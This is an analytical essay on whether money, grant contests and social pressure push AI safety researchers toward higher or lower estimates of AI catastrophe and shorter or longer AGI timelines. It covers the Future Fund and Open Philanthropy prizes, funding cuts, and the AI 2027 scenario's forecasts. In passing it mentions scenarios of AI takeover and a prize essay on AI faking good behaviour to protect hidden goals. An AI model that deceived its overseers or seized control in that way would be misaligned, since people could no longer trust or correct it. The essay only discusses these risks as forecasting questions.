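A fellowship programme that accepts 3% of its applicants could get better evidence by recording every applicant's p(doom) and timeline on the application form, hiding the answers from the selectors, and asking everyone again a year or two later. Suppose, as an invented example, that the average p(doom) rises from 15% to 22% among successful applicants and from 14% to 19% among those who narrowly missed a place. Both groups read the same news, so the 5-point rise among the unsuccessful applicants roughly measures its effect. Joining the field could explain at most the other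 2 points. Fellows spend months studying the subject, so even those 2 points could come from better information. Researchers would therefore also want to know which arguments had changed the fellows' minds.

Comparing people by the year they joined would also help. When safety work paid almost nothing, only someone who was very worried had much reason to do it. Once it paid well, it could also attract people who were moderately worried and liked the work or the salary. Better pay could therefore lower new recruits' average estimate of the risk, even if it raised some people's estimates after they joined. A survey that asked only for current views would combine the two effects and might find no change.

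## What grantmakers have paid for: high estimates or moderate ones

Safety salaries would push risk estimates up most strongly if funders preferred recipients who were worried about AI. Two large funders have in effect tested whether they have this preference by offering cash for arguments that would change their minds about AI in either direction. The sums were small compared with ordinary grants, but the terms were public and precise.

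### The Future Fund's prize

In September 2022 the Future Fund, part of the charitable foundation of the crypto exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that would improve its view of the future of AI. Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, said AI was among its top priorities, but that this depended on difficult judgement calls that outsiders had not examined enough. He thought it quite possible that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", or that the fund should focus on AI even more. He wanted to find out before the fund misspent hundreds of millions of dollars.

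Beckstead estimated a 15% probability that, if AGI arrived by 2070, humanity would lose control of it and, as a result, die out or lose much of its future potential. The fund promised $500,000 for a published analysis that moved his figure down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. It offered similar prizes for changing his 20% probability that AGI would arrive by 2043 and his 60% probability that it would arrive by 2100.

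These targets required different amounts of evidence, as measured by the change in odds. Beckstead's probability of 15% means odds of 15 to 85, or about 0.176. The prize for lowering his estimate to 7%, or odds of about 0.075, required dividing his odds by about 2.3. Raising his estimate to 35%, or odds of about 0.538, required multiplying them by about 3.1. For the $1.5 million prizes, the factors were about 5.7 downwards and 17 upwards.

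| Question | Prize | Factor needed to lower the estimate | Factor needed to raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070 (15%) | $500,000 | 2.3 (to 7%) | 3.1 (to 35%) |
| Catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070 (15%) | $1.5 million | 5.7 (to 3%) | 17 (to 75%) |
| AGI by 2043 (20%) | $500,000 | 2.3 (to 10%) | 3.3 (to 45%) |
| AGI by 2043 (20%) | $1.5 million | 8.1 (to 3%) | 12 (to 75%) |
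| AGI by 2100 (60%) | $500,000 | 3.5 (to 30%) | no prize |

An open-minded judge would also have expected to pay for arguments that lowered his estimate more often than for arguments that raised it. Suppose Beckstead had known that the contest would move him from 15% to either exactly 7% or exactly 35%. His expected final estimate had to equal his starting one, so he would have had to give 7% a probability of 5/7 (5/7 × 7% + 2/7 × 35% = 15%). For the thresholds of 3% and 75%, the lower one would have had a probability of 5/6. A writer who wanted only the money should therefore have argued that the risk was low, whereas the inflation charge would lead one to expect an AI safety funder to reward high estimates.

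Beckstead admitted that the prize encouraged people to hold views different from his own, and said this was hard to avoid. People who agreed with him could compete for $200,000 by writing the new standard work on one of the questions, and the fund offered the same amount for the best critique of its position.

He also conceded that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit the spending was a mistake. As a safeguard, a panel of superforecasters (generalist forecasters with a record of high measured accuracy) would review some of the entries. If the panel found that the fund had wrongly turned down a writer, that writer could receive $200,000 or more.

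Some forum readers still doubted that the funders were open to persuasion. One pointed out that outside experts had already reviewed the Open Philanthropy reports on which Beckstead relied, and asked why the reviews had changed so little. The economist Dietrich Vollrath, for example, had put the chance of AI causing explosive economic growth near zero. Others replied that the reviews were more favorable than this suggested, and that several had objected to false precision without offering a lower number. Another reader pointed out that a writer with evidence on both sides had a reason to publish only one side, because the fund would pay only for crossing a threshold.

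FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, about six weeks before the deadline, so the contest never settled who was right. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that it now seemed very unlikely that anyone would receive a prize.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy announced a smaller contest of its own so that the work people had already done for the prize would not be wasted. In the launch notice, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) invited essays on the probability of AGI by 2043, or on the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrives by 2070. The six winners would share $225,000.

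The judges were anonymous Open Philanthropy employees. According to the published rules, their estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to 50% for catastrophe. Two thirds of an essay's score depended on how much it changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on how well it clarified the underlying concepts.

The contest drew 135 entries. The winners appear in Schukraft (2023), *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

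| Winner | Prize | Thesis | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | $50,000 | Financial markets do not expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, in the next 30 years | Later AGI |
| Quintin Pope | $50,000 | Human evolution is no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment | Lower risk |
| David Wheaton | $37,500 | An AI that fakes good behaviour to protect hidden goals is less than 1% likely by default | Lower risk |
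| Zach Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Estimates of an AI takeover can start from the frequency of comparable past events | Depends on the events chosen |
| Michael Cohen | $25,000 | AI trained to imitate people probably does not threaten human existence | Lower risk, for one training method |
| Alex Bates | $25,000 | Uncertainty about each step of the argument makes a low-risk world the likeliest | Lower risk |

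Halperin, Mazlish and Chow argued from interest rates that investors did not seem to expect AI to make them much richer or kill them soon. People who expected either outcome would have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract money. Long-term rates, adjusted for inflation, were low. A reader with short timelines can accept this argument and conclude that the markets are wrong.

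Bates's argument concerns estimates that multiply a single probability for each step towards catastrophe. Suppose there are two steps, and an analyst thinks each is equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 90%. Using the average of 50% for each gives a risk of 25%. But the four possible combinations give risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, so the true risk is most likely under 10%. The average over the four is still 25%, and a funder deciding how much to spend on prevention should care about the average. Someone could therefore accept Bates's conclusion without recommending a smaller budget.

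The judges did not simply reward the most dismissive essays. EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists an entry by Ted Sanders arguing that transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely. The entry did not win a prize.

Open Philanthropy did not initially fund the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, in which generalists gave low estimates of AI risk. In December 2022 it recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's later research, and it gave a further $75,000 for the tournament. Schukraft called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to the funder's view of AI.

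A forum reader asked how far the contest had changed that view. He answered that the essays, taken together, had not moved the judges "a ton", and that it was no surprise the winners were more sceptical than the staff, since the funder had looked for the best challenges. Another reader was upset by the choice of winners because it looked as if Open Philanthropy was becoming less worried just as the problem had become most urgent. This reader wanted the announcement to open with a statement of the funder's actual views. That is one person's complaint, but it is an example of the social pressure that critics describe.

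When the contest opened, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that foundations usually appoint outside experts to judge a scientific prize, with one or two of their own staff at most. He argued that a panel drawn from a like-minded group would tend to confirm what the group already thought. Schukraft replied that he shared the worry about groupthink, and that he expected most entries to come from people with the same basic outlook as the staff. But the aim was to inform Open Philanthropy's own thinking, and he thought outside judges would find it harder to represent that. Both positions are reasonable, because insiders are well placed to judge which arguments persuade them but poorly placed to judge whether those arguments should.

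### Where the ordinary money goes

The two 2023 awards totalled $300,000, less than 0.2% of the $168 million Open Philanthropy committed to AI safety the following year. Adding a third of the $6.3 million for the Forecasting Research Institute raises the share to about 1.4%, but the institute studies forecasting and is not a sceptics' organisation.

That is only a rough guide to scale. It doesn't show how much goes to sceptics, because funders classify grants by subject rather than by how worried the recipients are. *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023), a grant record from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, lists the prizes for doubting the danger under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", the same heading as grants to people trying to prevent that danger.

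Most of the ordinary grant money goes to people who already think the risk is large enough to work on. This is partly unavoidable, because a grant to reduce a danger will mostly attract people who believe the danger is real. Some of the money also reaches people who turn out to be sceptics, such as the founders of Mechanize, who had worked at Epoch AI, one of Coefficient's grantees.

Still, Halperin and his two co-authors would have received about $17,000 each if they split their prize evenly, while a safety researcher can draw a good salary for years. A young economist deciding whether to specialise in doubting AI risk or in reducing it would find steady philanthropic money only for reducing it. This affects which arguments people have time to develop, even if no grantmaker prefers alarming numbers.

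The risk estimate that separates people who get grants from people who don't also seems to be lower than critics assume. The contest's judges all worked for the same funder, and their estimates of the chance of catastrophe ranged from 5% to 50%. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the funder's best-known report on the subject in 2021, put it at about 5%. Someone who thinks the risk is 5% may well find it worth a career and a grant, while someone who thinks it is 0.01% usually won't. The ordinary grants are therefore evidence that taking the danger seriously helps people get funded, but much weaker evidence that an estimate of 50% helps more than one of 5%.

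### The complaint that the funder prefers moderates

Yudkowsky (2025) believes that Open Philanthropy's money favoured estimates that were too low. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* gives two examples. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report put the median date for transformative AI about 30 years away, and Carlsmith's put the risk of ruin at about 5%. He recalled staff telling him that these reports represented the funder's view, and that MIRI should address its funding requests to people who held it.

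He asked former and current staff to prove him wrong with evidence from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They had to show that people with shorter timelines and higher estimates of ruin had controlled substantial funding, or that the funder had publicly promoted their views. He would not count tolerance of dissent in discussions or invitations to give talks.

Participants familiar with the funder contradicted him. One wrote that many staff put the chance of catastrophe above 10% and expected timelines shorter than 30 years, and that most of the safety money had gone to work aimed at such scenarios. Another had thought Carlsmith's low estimate was silly at the time, and believed most colleagues who made AI grants had higher ones. A third quoted Holden Karnofsky, who wrote in late 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone confident that the odds of an AI takeover were under 10%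 or over 90%.

These are recollections, mostly years old, from people with reputations at stake. MIRI had wanted the money, so Yudkowsky also has an interest in the answer. The grant record is only limited evidence for his view, since Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million in 2017 even though MIRI's leaders were far more pessimistic than the funder's published reports. But a more moderate institute might have received more. The public record may also understate how urgent some insiders thought the problem was. One participant remembered a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to the funder took short timelines seriously but asked for confidentiality because they feared encouraging others to build AI.

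One commenter in the thread cited the 2023 contest as further evidence, arguing that Open Philanthropy had predictably given all the prize money to essays with longer timelines and lower risk estimates, because those criticisms let an institution appear open-minded without becoming more extreme.

Whether the result was suspicious depends on what people submitted, and the announcement gives no breakdown of the 135 entries. If half of them had argued for greater risk or earlier AGI, six winners chosen at random would all have argued the other way less than 2% of the time (0.5⁶). If four in five entries were sceptical, this would have happened about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). The judges were also looking for considerations that were new to them. They had presumably heard the case for alarm at work, so an essay that repeated it would have had trouble winning even with a fair panel.

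### Groups that lost their funding

A separate complaint is that the main funder avoids people who might embarrass it, whatever their estimates. In *An update from Good Ventures*, Berger (2024) announced in June that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation would stop funding a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. He apologised to the affected groups and warned that depending so heavily on one funder was a structural risk.

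The areas included research on whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration, and community-building among rationalists. The head of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, said the policy worked as a blacklist. By this account, a group that worked in a forbidden area could lose its funding for all its other work, including AI safety, and several Open Philanthropy staff members had confirmed this.

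Moskovitz accepted that the cuts were broad. He said in the discussion that he had first tried to make finer distinctions, but could not predict well enough which grants he would later regret, and had no time to judge every case. He objected to the phrase "PR risk" as too narrow, because controversial grants also took up his attention, caused him stress and reduced his political influence. He thought research on the minds of AI systems encouraged people to picture AI safety as a worry about the Terminator. He blamed the rationalists' habits of discussion for making room for offensive views, and wrote that he could control whether he fueled it.

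None of these reasons was that the grantees' estimates of AI risk were too high. In one case he was protecting the credibility of the warnings. Later in 2024 the head of Lightcone listed founders of the field who, he believed, could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money for the work they thought most important. The list included Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo and Bostrom, but also Yudkowsky's longtime critic Robin Hanson. If the list is right, Open Philanthropy was avoiding controversy whether the estimates of risk were high or low.

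The list's author admitted that it is partly guesswork. He guessed, with considerable doubt, that Redwood Research would be turned down if it applied, but it now depends on Coefficient's money. A researcher at an AI company added that many early members of the field did not need the money, because they worked for companies or governments.

A participant with experience of policy work made a more specific accusation, that Open Philanthropy had tried to block or restrain several people who wanted to explain the danger of AI to politicians in plain terms. The participant expected the funder to say that these people were too inexperienced, and granted that some of this gatekeeping may have prevented harm. Such gatekeeping would reward cautious speakers over alarming ones, even if their private estimates were the same. The participant named no cases, so readers cannot check the accusation.

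The policy has since loosened. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures would again consider funding research on the minds of AI systems, and was open to right-of-centre AI policy work, which critics had accused it of avoiding. Moskovitz has since also backed Lightcone Commons, which shares a name with the group that had complained.

### Donors with bolder tastes

Groups that Open Philanthropy turned down could sometimes find other donors. The head of Lightcone named Jaan Tallinn, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb as donors attracted by the field's stranger ideas. Buterin gave MIRI several million dollars in 2021, the year of its record income. Donors like these have kept some of the most pessimistic people in the field at work.

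The Future of Life Institute goes further and, through its programme for online creators, pays people to warn about AI. A creator who concluded that the danger was small would have little to offer the programme. Of the funders discussed here, the institute creates the clearest incentive for alarm, though that incentive is tied to a message and not to any particular p(doom).

The other funders' records point in different directions. The Future Fund's terms made it easier to get paid for arguing that the danger was low, but the fund collapsed before it paid anyone for doing so. Open Philanthropy gave small prizes mainly for scepticism and large grants for work on the danger, across estimates from about 5% upwards. It preferred grantees who would not embarrass it. Tallinn and the cryptocurrency donors were more willing to support people with extreme estimates or odd interests. Someone trying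 to appeal to all these funders would do best with a serious but respectable estimate, perhaps between 5% and 50%, which is far above the superforecasters' estimates and well below Yudkowsky's.

### Applications that nobody wrote

A list of grants cannot show how a funder treated the applicants it rejected. Suppose one funder receives 380 applications from worried researchers and 20 from sceptics, and accepts 10% of each. It makes 38 grants to worried researchers and 2 to sceptics. A second funder receives 380 applications from worried researchers and 100 from sceptics, and accepts 10% of the worried researchers but only 2% of the sceptics. It also makes 38 grants to worried researchers and 2 to sceptics. Only someone who saw the rejected applications could tell that the second funder was harder on sceptics.

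Rejections would not settle the matter either, because people who expect a refusal often don't apply. People with very high estimates may likewise tone down a proposal or take it to another donor. In the 2024 discussion, Moskovitz accepted the word of someone closer to the grantees that his decisions had had a chilling effect. He said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it if he could.

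## Short timelines in fundraising and recruitment

People who want a funder's attention can stress how soon a danger will arrive as well as how large it is. In July 2019 Jessica Taylor, the former MIRI researcher who compared talk of imminent AI with the missile gap, argued that people were predicting AGI too early because they were rewarded for it. Her essay *The AI Timelines Scam* opens with an unnamed AI organisation whose leaders claimed that AGI would probably arrive within 20 years. They kept many of their reasons secret, saying that publishing them would help others build AGI sooner. A colleague of Taylor's called this a really good lie because nobody could disprove it.

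### A scam or an honest bias

Taylor thought several pressures pushed people toward short timelines, and money was the most obvious. A project's leader has to persuade funders that the work is worth the cost, and AI research looks more valuable if powerful AI is close. Her example was the Human Brain Project, whose founder said in 2009 that a simulated human brain might be ten years away. The European Union later promised the project about a billion euros, and nobody has produced the simulation. Secrecy then protects such predictions from criticism that might correct them.

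Fear of a rival's lead can also justify spending. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers, and the American and British governments responded with programmes of their own. The Japanese project fell far short of its aims.

Finally, Taylor argued that researchers punish people who question the hype. She examined Twitter replies to Gary Marcus and argued that his critics attacked him without showing that he was wrong about the limits of deep learning, the method behind modern AI. One of the academics she quoted weakened this example by replying that she had taken him slightly out of context and that he was considerably more sceptical about AGI than Marcus was. Taylor added a note to the essay.

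Scott Alexander objected to the word "scam". He thought Taylor used it for honest reporting of unconsciously biased reasoning, which most people would not call a scam. He expected that she would be offended if he called her a liar and then retreated to saying that she was probably a bit biased, like everyone else. Taylor replied that Bernie Madoff ran a pyramid scheme whether or not he was conscious of lying. A donor deciding whether to trust a researcher's other claims needs to know whether the researcher is lying or mistaken, though the difference may not matter to an investor who has lost money.

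His more important objection was that the argument is easy to vary, a point a forum user would also make about talk of incentives in 2023. He felt that Taylor could have written an equally convincing essay about bias towards long timelines, and another participant outlined one. Prominent AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, were then saying that AGI was nowhere close. Researchers who had lived through the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after inflated promises, regarded long timelines as the respectable view. Taylor answered that she could not have written the opposite essay without lying, and that courts can judge between cases even though a lawyer can argue anything. But courts hear both sides before they judge, and her essay presented only one.

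Alexander accepted that businesses were probably too optimistic about timelines, but said that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits. A participant replied that nonprofits and universities had even more reason to call a new technology dangerous, since they sell advice on how to handle it. Neither had data, and Alexander suggested collecting some by asking AI researchers which opinions about timelines they would feel uncomfortable expressing.

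Another participant proposed a partial remedy for the problem of secrecy. People with confidential reasons for their forecasts can still publish their probabilities and say roughly how much their confidence depends on arguments they won't share. Outsiders could then discount that part and check the forecast when its date arrives.

### Urgency in career advice

Career advice is likely to show the pressure Taylor described, because an adviser who says that time is short is usually asking for something. One post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued against taking a master's degree. Its author, who was on a four-year leave from one and did not expect to return, weighted future periods by how much a person could still achieve if the critical moment came then. The years before 2029 received 44% of the total weight. The author concluded that it is better to arrive at a fire immediately with a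 weaker hose, but added that some people should still get the degree.

This advice includes numbers, which makes it easier to criticise than a bare appeal to urgency. But the numbers combine probability with importance, so the 44% is higher than the author's estimate of the chance of AGI before 2029.

The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, wrote that the risk had been too high and too close for at least two years, and asked readers to lobby their representatives. She gave no probability and wanted people to discuss timelines less, because a good plan should work whether AGI takes three years or ten.

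She also described how recruits respond to short timelines. Several people who asked her for career advice thought a PhD was obviously out of the question. Others gave up projects that might peak in 2029 and spent months looking for faster ones, which tended to be worse. This is one campaigner's experience, but the mistake she describes, treating a median date as a deadline, is easy to make. A forecaster whose median is 2029 thinks AGI is as likely to arrive after that year as before it.

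Someone writing a new AI guide for 80,000 Hours argued that many people should keep building skills and connections into the 2030s. The writer reasoned that this could make them about ten times as influential, a fivefold gain on average even with a 50% chance of being too late. The same writer had been publishing articles that made the case for short timelines to readers new to it. Someone who read only those articles might feel more hurried than the writer intended.

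It is not clear that short timelines brought in much money at this point. A user in the same discussion complained that Open Philanthropy's overall spending did not look like that of an organisation expecting AGI soon. The funder has since increased its AI spending and given shorter timelines as a reason, but it was changing its own view and had no donations to gain by doing so.

### Why urgency can exceed probability

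An organisation can honestly spend most of its effort on a scenario it considers unlikely. Suppose that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and that work aimed at that scenario would do five times as much good, if it happened, as work aimed at a later arrival. The early scenario then has a weight of 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, and the later one 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If each doubling of the effort on a scenario brings the same improvement, the best choice is to split effort in proportion to these weights, which gives the early scenario 1.0/(1.0 + 0.8), or about 56%.

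An outsider who saw this organisation's budget might conclude that its staff thought AGI was more likely than not within five years. That would overstate the staff's estimate by a factor of almost three, even though nobody had exaggerated anything. The distortion would begin if the staff did not correct the outsider, or came to believe the higher figure themselves.

The assumed fivefold difference in value needs as much scrutiny as the probability. If the difference were twofold, the early scenario would deserve a third of the effort, and if there were no difference, it would deserve 20%. Nobody can measure the difference, and the people who estimate it often benefit from a high estimate.

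Work on AI safety may matter more if AGI arrives early than if it arrives late. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, points out that few people will have had time to work on the problem if AGI arrives early, so each of them matters more. Researchers also know more about the systems involved, because these will resemble today's. People who prepare for an early arrival can change plans if it doesn't come, but those who prepare for a late one may run out of time. But many people in the field are young and will have more influence later, and some projects, such as international agreements, can't be rushed. Delaney finds the case for acting on short timelines slightly stronger and suggests planning around the 30th percentile, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will have arrived.

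This reasoning also separates urgency from p(doom). According to Delaney, people who think catastrophe is unlikely should concentrate on unusually early scenarios, because most of the danger lies there. People who think it is very likely might do better to concentrate on late scenarios, when their work has a chance of succeeding. A high p(doom) and a short timeline therefore lead to different plans, although critics often treat them as parts of the same sales pitch.

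In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, and the researcher Mia Taylor questioned the usual conclusion that people can do more good by planning for short timelines. They compared three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They agreed that an early date makes an AI takeover more likely and leaves fewer people working to prevent it. But they argued that preventing a takeover is worth more if the world is otherwise likely to go well, and that the chance of it going well also depends on the date.

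Mia Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chance of avoiding several other disasters, including a tiny group seizing power, and multiplied the results. Taylor's estimates made the future worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one, and MacAskill's made it worth 1.54 times as much. If he is right, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as cutting it by about one and a half points in the 2027 scenario. For someone who also thought the 2035 scenario was twice as likely, the cut in the 2027 scenario would need to be about three points.

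One analysis concluded that experienced researchers who can start immediately should probably still focus on scenarios in which AGI arrives early, but that funders should focus on arrival closer to 2035. If AGI is two years away, there is too little time to train staff and start projects, and it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully. The analysis tentatively recommended that people working on problems other than AI takeover plan for arrival around 2045. The argument therefore supports urgent appeals for experienced staff better than urgent appeals for money, although a charity that needs money has more reason to ask for it.

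Many of the numbers behind this are guesses, according to MacAskill and Mia Taylor, who said that making the estimates on another day could have reversed the ranking. A participant in a discussion of *Broad Timelines*, a forum post on planning for a wide range of dates, thought that work aimed at an early arrival of AGI usually remains useful if AGI comes later, while work aimed at a late arrival is less useful if it comes early. If so, acting too urgently does less harm than it seems to.

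### AI 2027

The best-known short-timeline document is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025. It describes AI systems that automate programming in early 2027 and far surpass people at every mental task by the end of that year. In the ending its authors considered more likely, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Eli Lifland, a co-author, discussed it with Filan (2026) on episode 50 of the podcast AXRP.

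Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027 when the team began writing in early 2024, but it had moved to 2028 by publication. Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction, the single most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change".

The AI 2027 team used a survey to choose the title. Kokotajlo's favourites were "What 2027 Looks Like" and "Crunchtime 2027". Another candidate, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", was paired with a web address containing the year. One co-author wrote that how well the idea would spread had played no explicit part in choosing 2027, but recalled giving some weight to the argument that people needed to hear how soon things could change.

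A scenario named after the most likely year for AGI will often sound more urgent than its authors feel. If a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, then 15% for 2027, 13% for 2028, 10% for 2029 and 8% for 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later decades, the most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2030. Both years are honest summaries of the forecast, and the earlier one makes a better title. A comment on *Thoughts on AI 2027* claimed that almost nobody associated with AI 2027 expected events to move as fast as they do in the scenario.

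Lifland told Filan that the title AI 2027 had made readers focus on the date more than the authors expected. They had included a second, less deadly ending partly because they feared a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. When critics asked for a new title, Kokotajlo worried about misleading people but thought renaming the scenario would have large downsides and only repeat what the authors had said from the start.

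AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces the history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts. The table gives some of their median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at practically all mental work. The project inferred Kokotajlo's earliest figure from his forecast on a related question.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
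|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when they published *AI 2027* | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

The dates then began to move earlier again. Lifland told Filan that he might soon bring his date forward to 2034 because of a new Anthropic model and the rapid revenue growth of the company's coding tool. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that its timelines had shortened slightly.

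### Whether incentives explain the revisions

Within nine months of the scenario that made him famous, Kokotajlo published a median about two and a half years later than his old one. If fame and donations were holding him to a near date, he should have been most reluctant to change it then. Lifland moved his median later by more than three years. Newspapers treated these changes as an embarrassing retreat, partly because they compared the year previously given as most likely with the new median. The later shift back toward earlier dates is also what one would expect of people following mixed evidence.

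This doesn't entirely rule out the influence of incentives. By late 2025 it was clear that AI was behind the scenario's schedule, so a forecaster who cared about his reputation would have moved the date whatever his funders preferred. Lifland's revision is better evidence against that influence, because a median of 2031 posed no risk to his reputation. The scenario's title also stayed the same while the forecasts moved, so the most alarming date remained the most visible.

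Lifland's history includes some evidence of social pressure. In 2021 he discounted the field's short timelines because he thought people in AI safety were biased towards them, or had joined because of them. In mid-2024 he moved his median from 2038 to 2035, and he believes one reason was spending time around people with shorter timelines. They may have given him good arguments, but this is the kind of shift critics have in mind.

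His forecasting method left room for bias. He started from METR's measurements of the longest tasks AI systems can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a task takes a person. He then had to decide whether that length would keep doubling at a steady pace or double ever faster. In the original model he gave each possibility 45%, with 10% for a slowdown. In the newer one he gives about 90% to ever faster doubling. Past data can't settle the matter, so he relied on intuitions, such as whether it is harder for an AI to progress from one-minute to five-minute tasks than from hundred-year to five-hundred-year tasks.

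Like the consultant who evaluated a medical device, Lifland could have leaned towards the expected answer without noticing. Unlike the consultant, he wrote down his judgements before he could see what date they implied. He also published the model, so outsiders could find mistakes in it. His median moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because of their corrections and partly because of evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. By Zhang's test, motivated errors would lead to corrections that make the conclusion less alarming, as happened here, although one case could easily be chance. In January 2026, Lifland expected the automation of programming about a year and a half later than his new model predicted, and AGI about a year and a half earlier.

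### The price of a missed date

The rewards for predicting that something will happen soon arrive before anyone can check the prediction. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* drew many people into AI safety, and the European Union promised the Human Brain Project its money several years before the founder's ten-year prediction came due in 2019. Any damage to forecasters' credibility comes later, and the whole field may have to share it. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* predicts a financial crash in AI that could damage the credibility of people who say AGI is imminent. This difference in timing gives sincere forecasters, as well as cynical ones, an incentive to predict short timelines.

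Some forum readers saw a more immediate problem. If advocates convince investors that AGI is near but not that it is dangerous, the investors may put more money into building it.

Careful wording protects a forecaster's reputation better than it protects the field's. Lifland put Kokotajlo's probability of AGI by the end of 2027 at roughly 20%, and if AGI has not arrived by 2028, that won't show the estimate was wrong. Only a long series of such forecasts can show whether someone's 20% is too high. But the public will remember the year in the title "AI 2027". One reader who thought the timelines too aggressive still expected little harm from this, because nobody will mind the title if AI is plainly transforming the world by then, and if it isn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have helped.

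People in the field sometimes argue against predictions that would help them raise money. Anthropic has predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a safety researcher expected that prediction to be clearly refuted by mid-2027. The researcher also expected AI to make engineers at the leading companies about twice as fast by early 2027, so both sides expected rapid progress but disagreed about dates.

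The people who distrusted short timelines in 2019 have so far been less accurate about the pace of AI progress than the people they distrusted. Sarah Constantin, who took part in the discussion of Taylor's essay, had expected public enthusiasm for AI to collapse and cost legitimate research its funding. Six years later she wrote that she had been "way too bearish" about AI's practical impact, and that its boosters, whatever their incentives, had been right that people underrated it. Lifland, who was not enthusiastic about short timelines at the time, admitted in 2022 that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated AI progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Forecasting tournaments have since measured such errors more systematically.

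The predictions about AGI are still unresolved. Taylor's conclusion cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected it within about ten years, which means by roughly 2029. The unnamed organisation's prediction runs to 2039. Taylor wrote that she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had believed the technical arguments that AGI was near. Her case against the predictors' motives therefore depended on her judgement of the technology, and readers who disagreed with that judgement had little reason to accept her case.

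## Pressures toward lower or milder claims

Some members of the AI safety field say that colleagues who are badly frightened in private sound calm in front of officials, journalists and AI companies. If they are right, the field's public statements understate how worried its members are. Jessica Taylor, also in the field, thought by contrast that people in AI gained by sounding urgent.

### Alarm in private, caution in public

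In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who founded the AI safety start-up Conjecture, described reasoning they had heard from too many people in AI safety. These people would have liked progress toward AGI to stop, but considered that infeasible. They feared that anyone who asked for a stop would seem extreme and lose influence over milder policies that might pass, so they argued for the milder policies and didn't mention that they wanted a stop. Leahy and Alfour called this "lying for personal gain". They consider it lying even if every sentence is true, because it predictably leaves listeners with a false belief. Alfour defended that definition in a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, after readers objected that leaving something out is not a lie.

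Leahy and Alfour's main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which an AI company promises to hold back more powerful systems until it has safeguards to match. They claimed that many people in AI safety praised these policies loudly while hardly mentioning their belief that a saner world would already have stopped. When the two then called for a halt, people told them that most of the field disagreed.

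They accused Paul Christiano, who helped develop the idea, of the "loudest silence". He replied that he had never hidden his views, and that he often said the risk would be lower if the world could agree to build AI later and more slowly. His risk estimates were public. That autumn the campaign group Control AI sent a truck around Parliament Square in London, playing a video in which he gave a 50% chance of doom.

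Other readers denied holding the belief that Leahy and Alfour attributed to the field. One put p(doom) at roughly 35%, but thought that a regulator enforcing well-designed scaling policies could cut the risk to below 5%. Someone with those estimates can sincerely prefer regulation to a halt. A defender of such policies was happy to say on the record that they would press a magic button to stop AGI progress for 50 years, but did not think it important for everyone to say so.

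Eli Tyre, who had recently spoken to people in AI policy while helping to evaluate a grant, agreed with much of the complaint. He said they say things they believe but leave out other beliefs that sound too strange. For example, they argue for regulation because AI could help someone make a biological weapon, which does worry them, but say less about AI taking control. Tyre suspected that many would play down the risk of a takeover even if asked directly, though he had no specific evidence.

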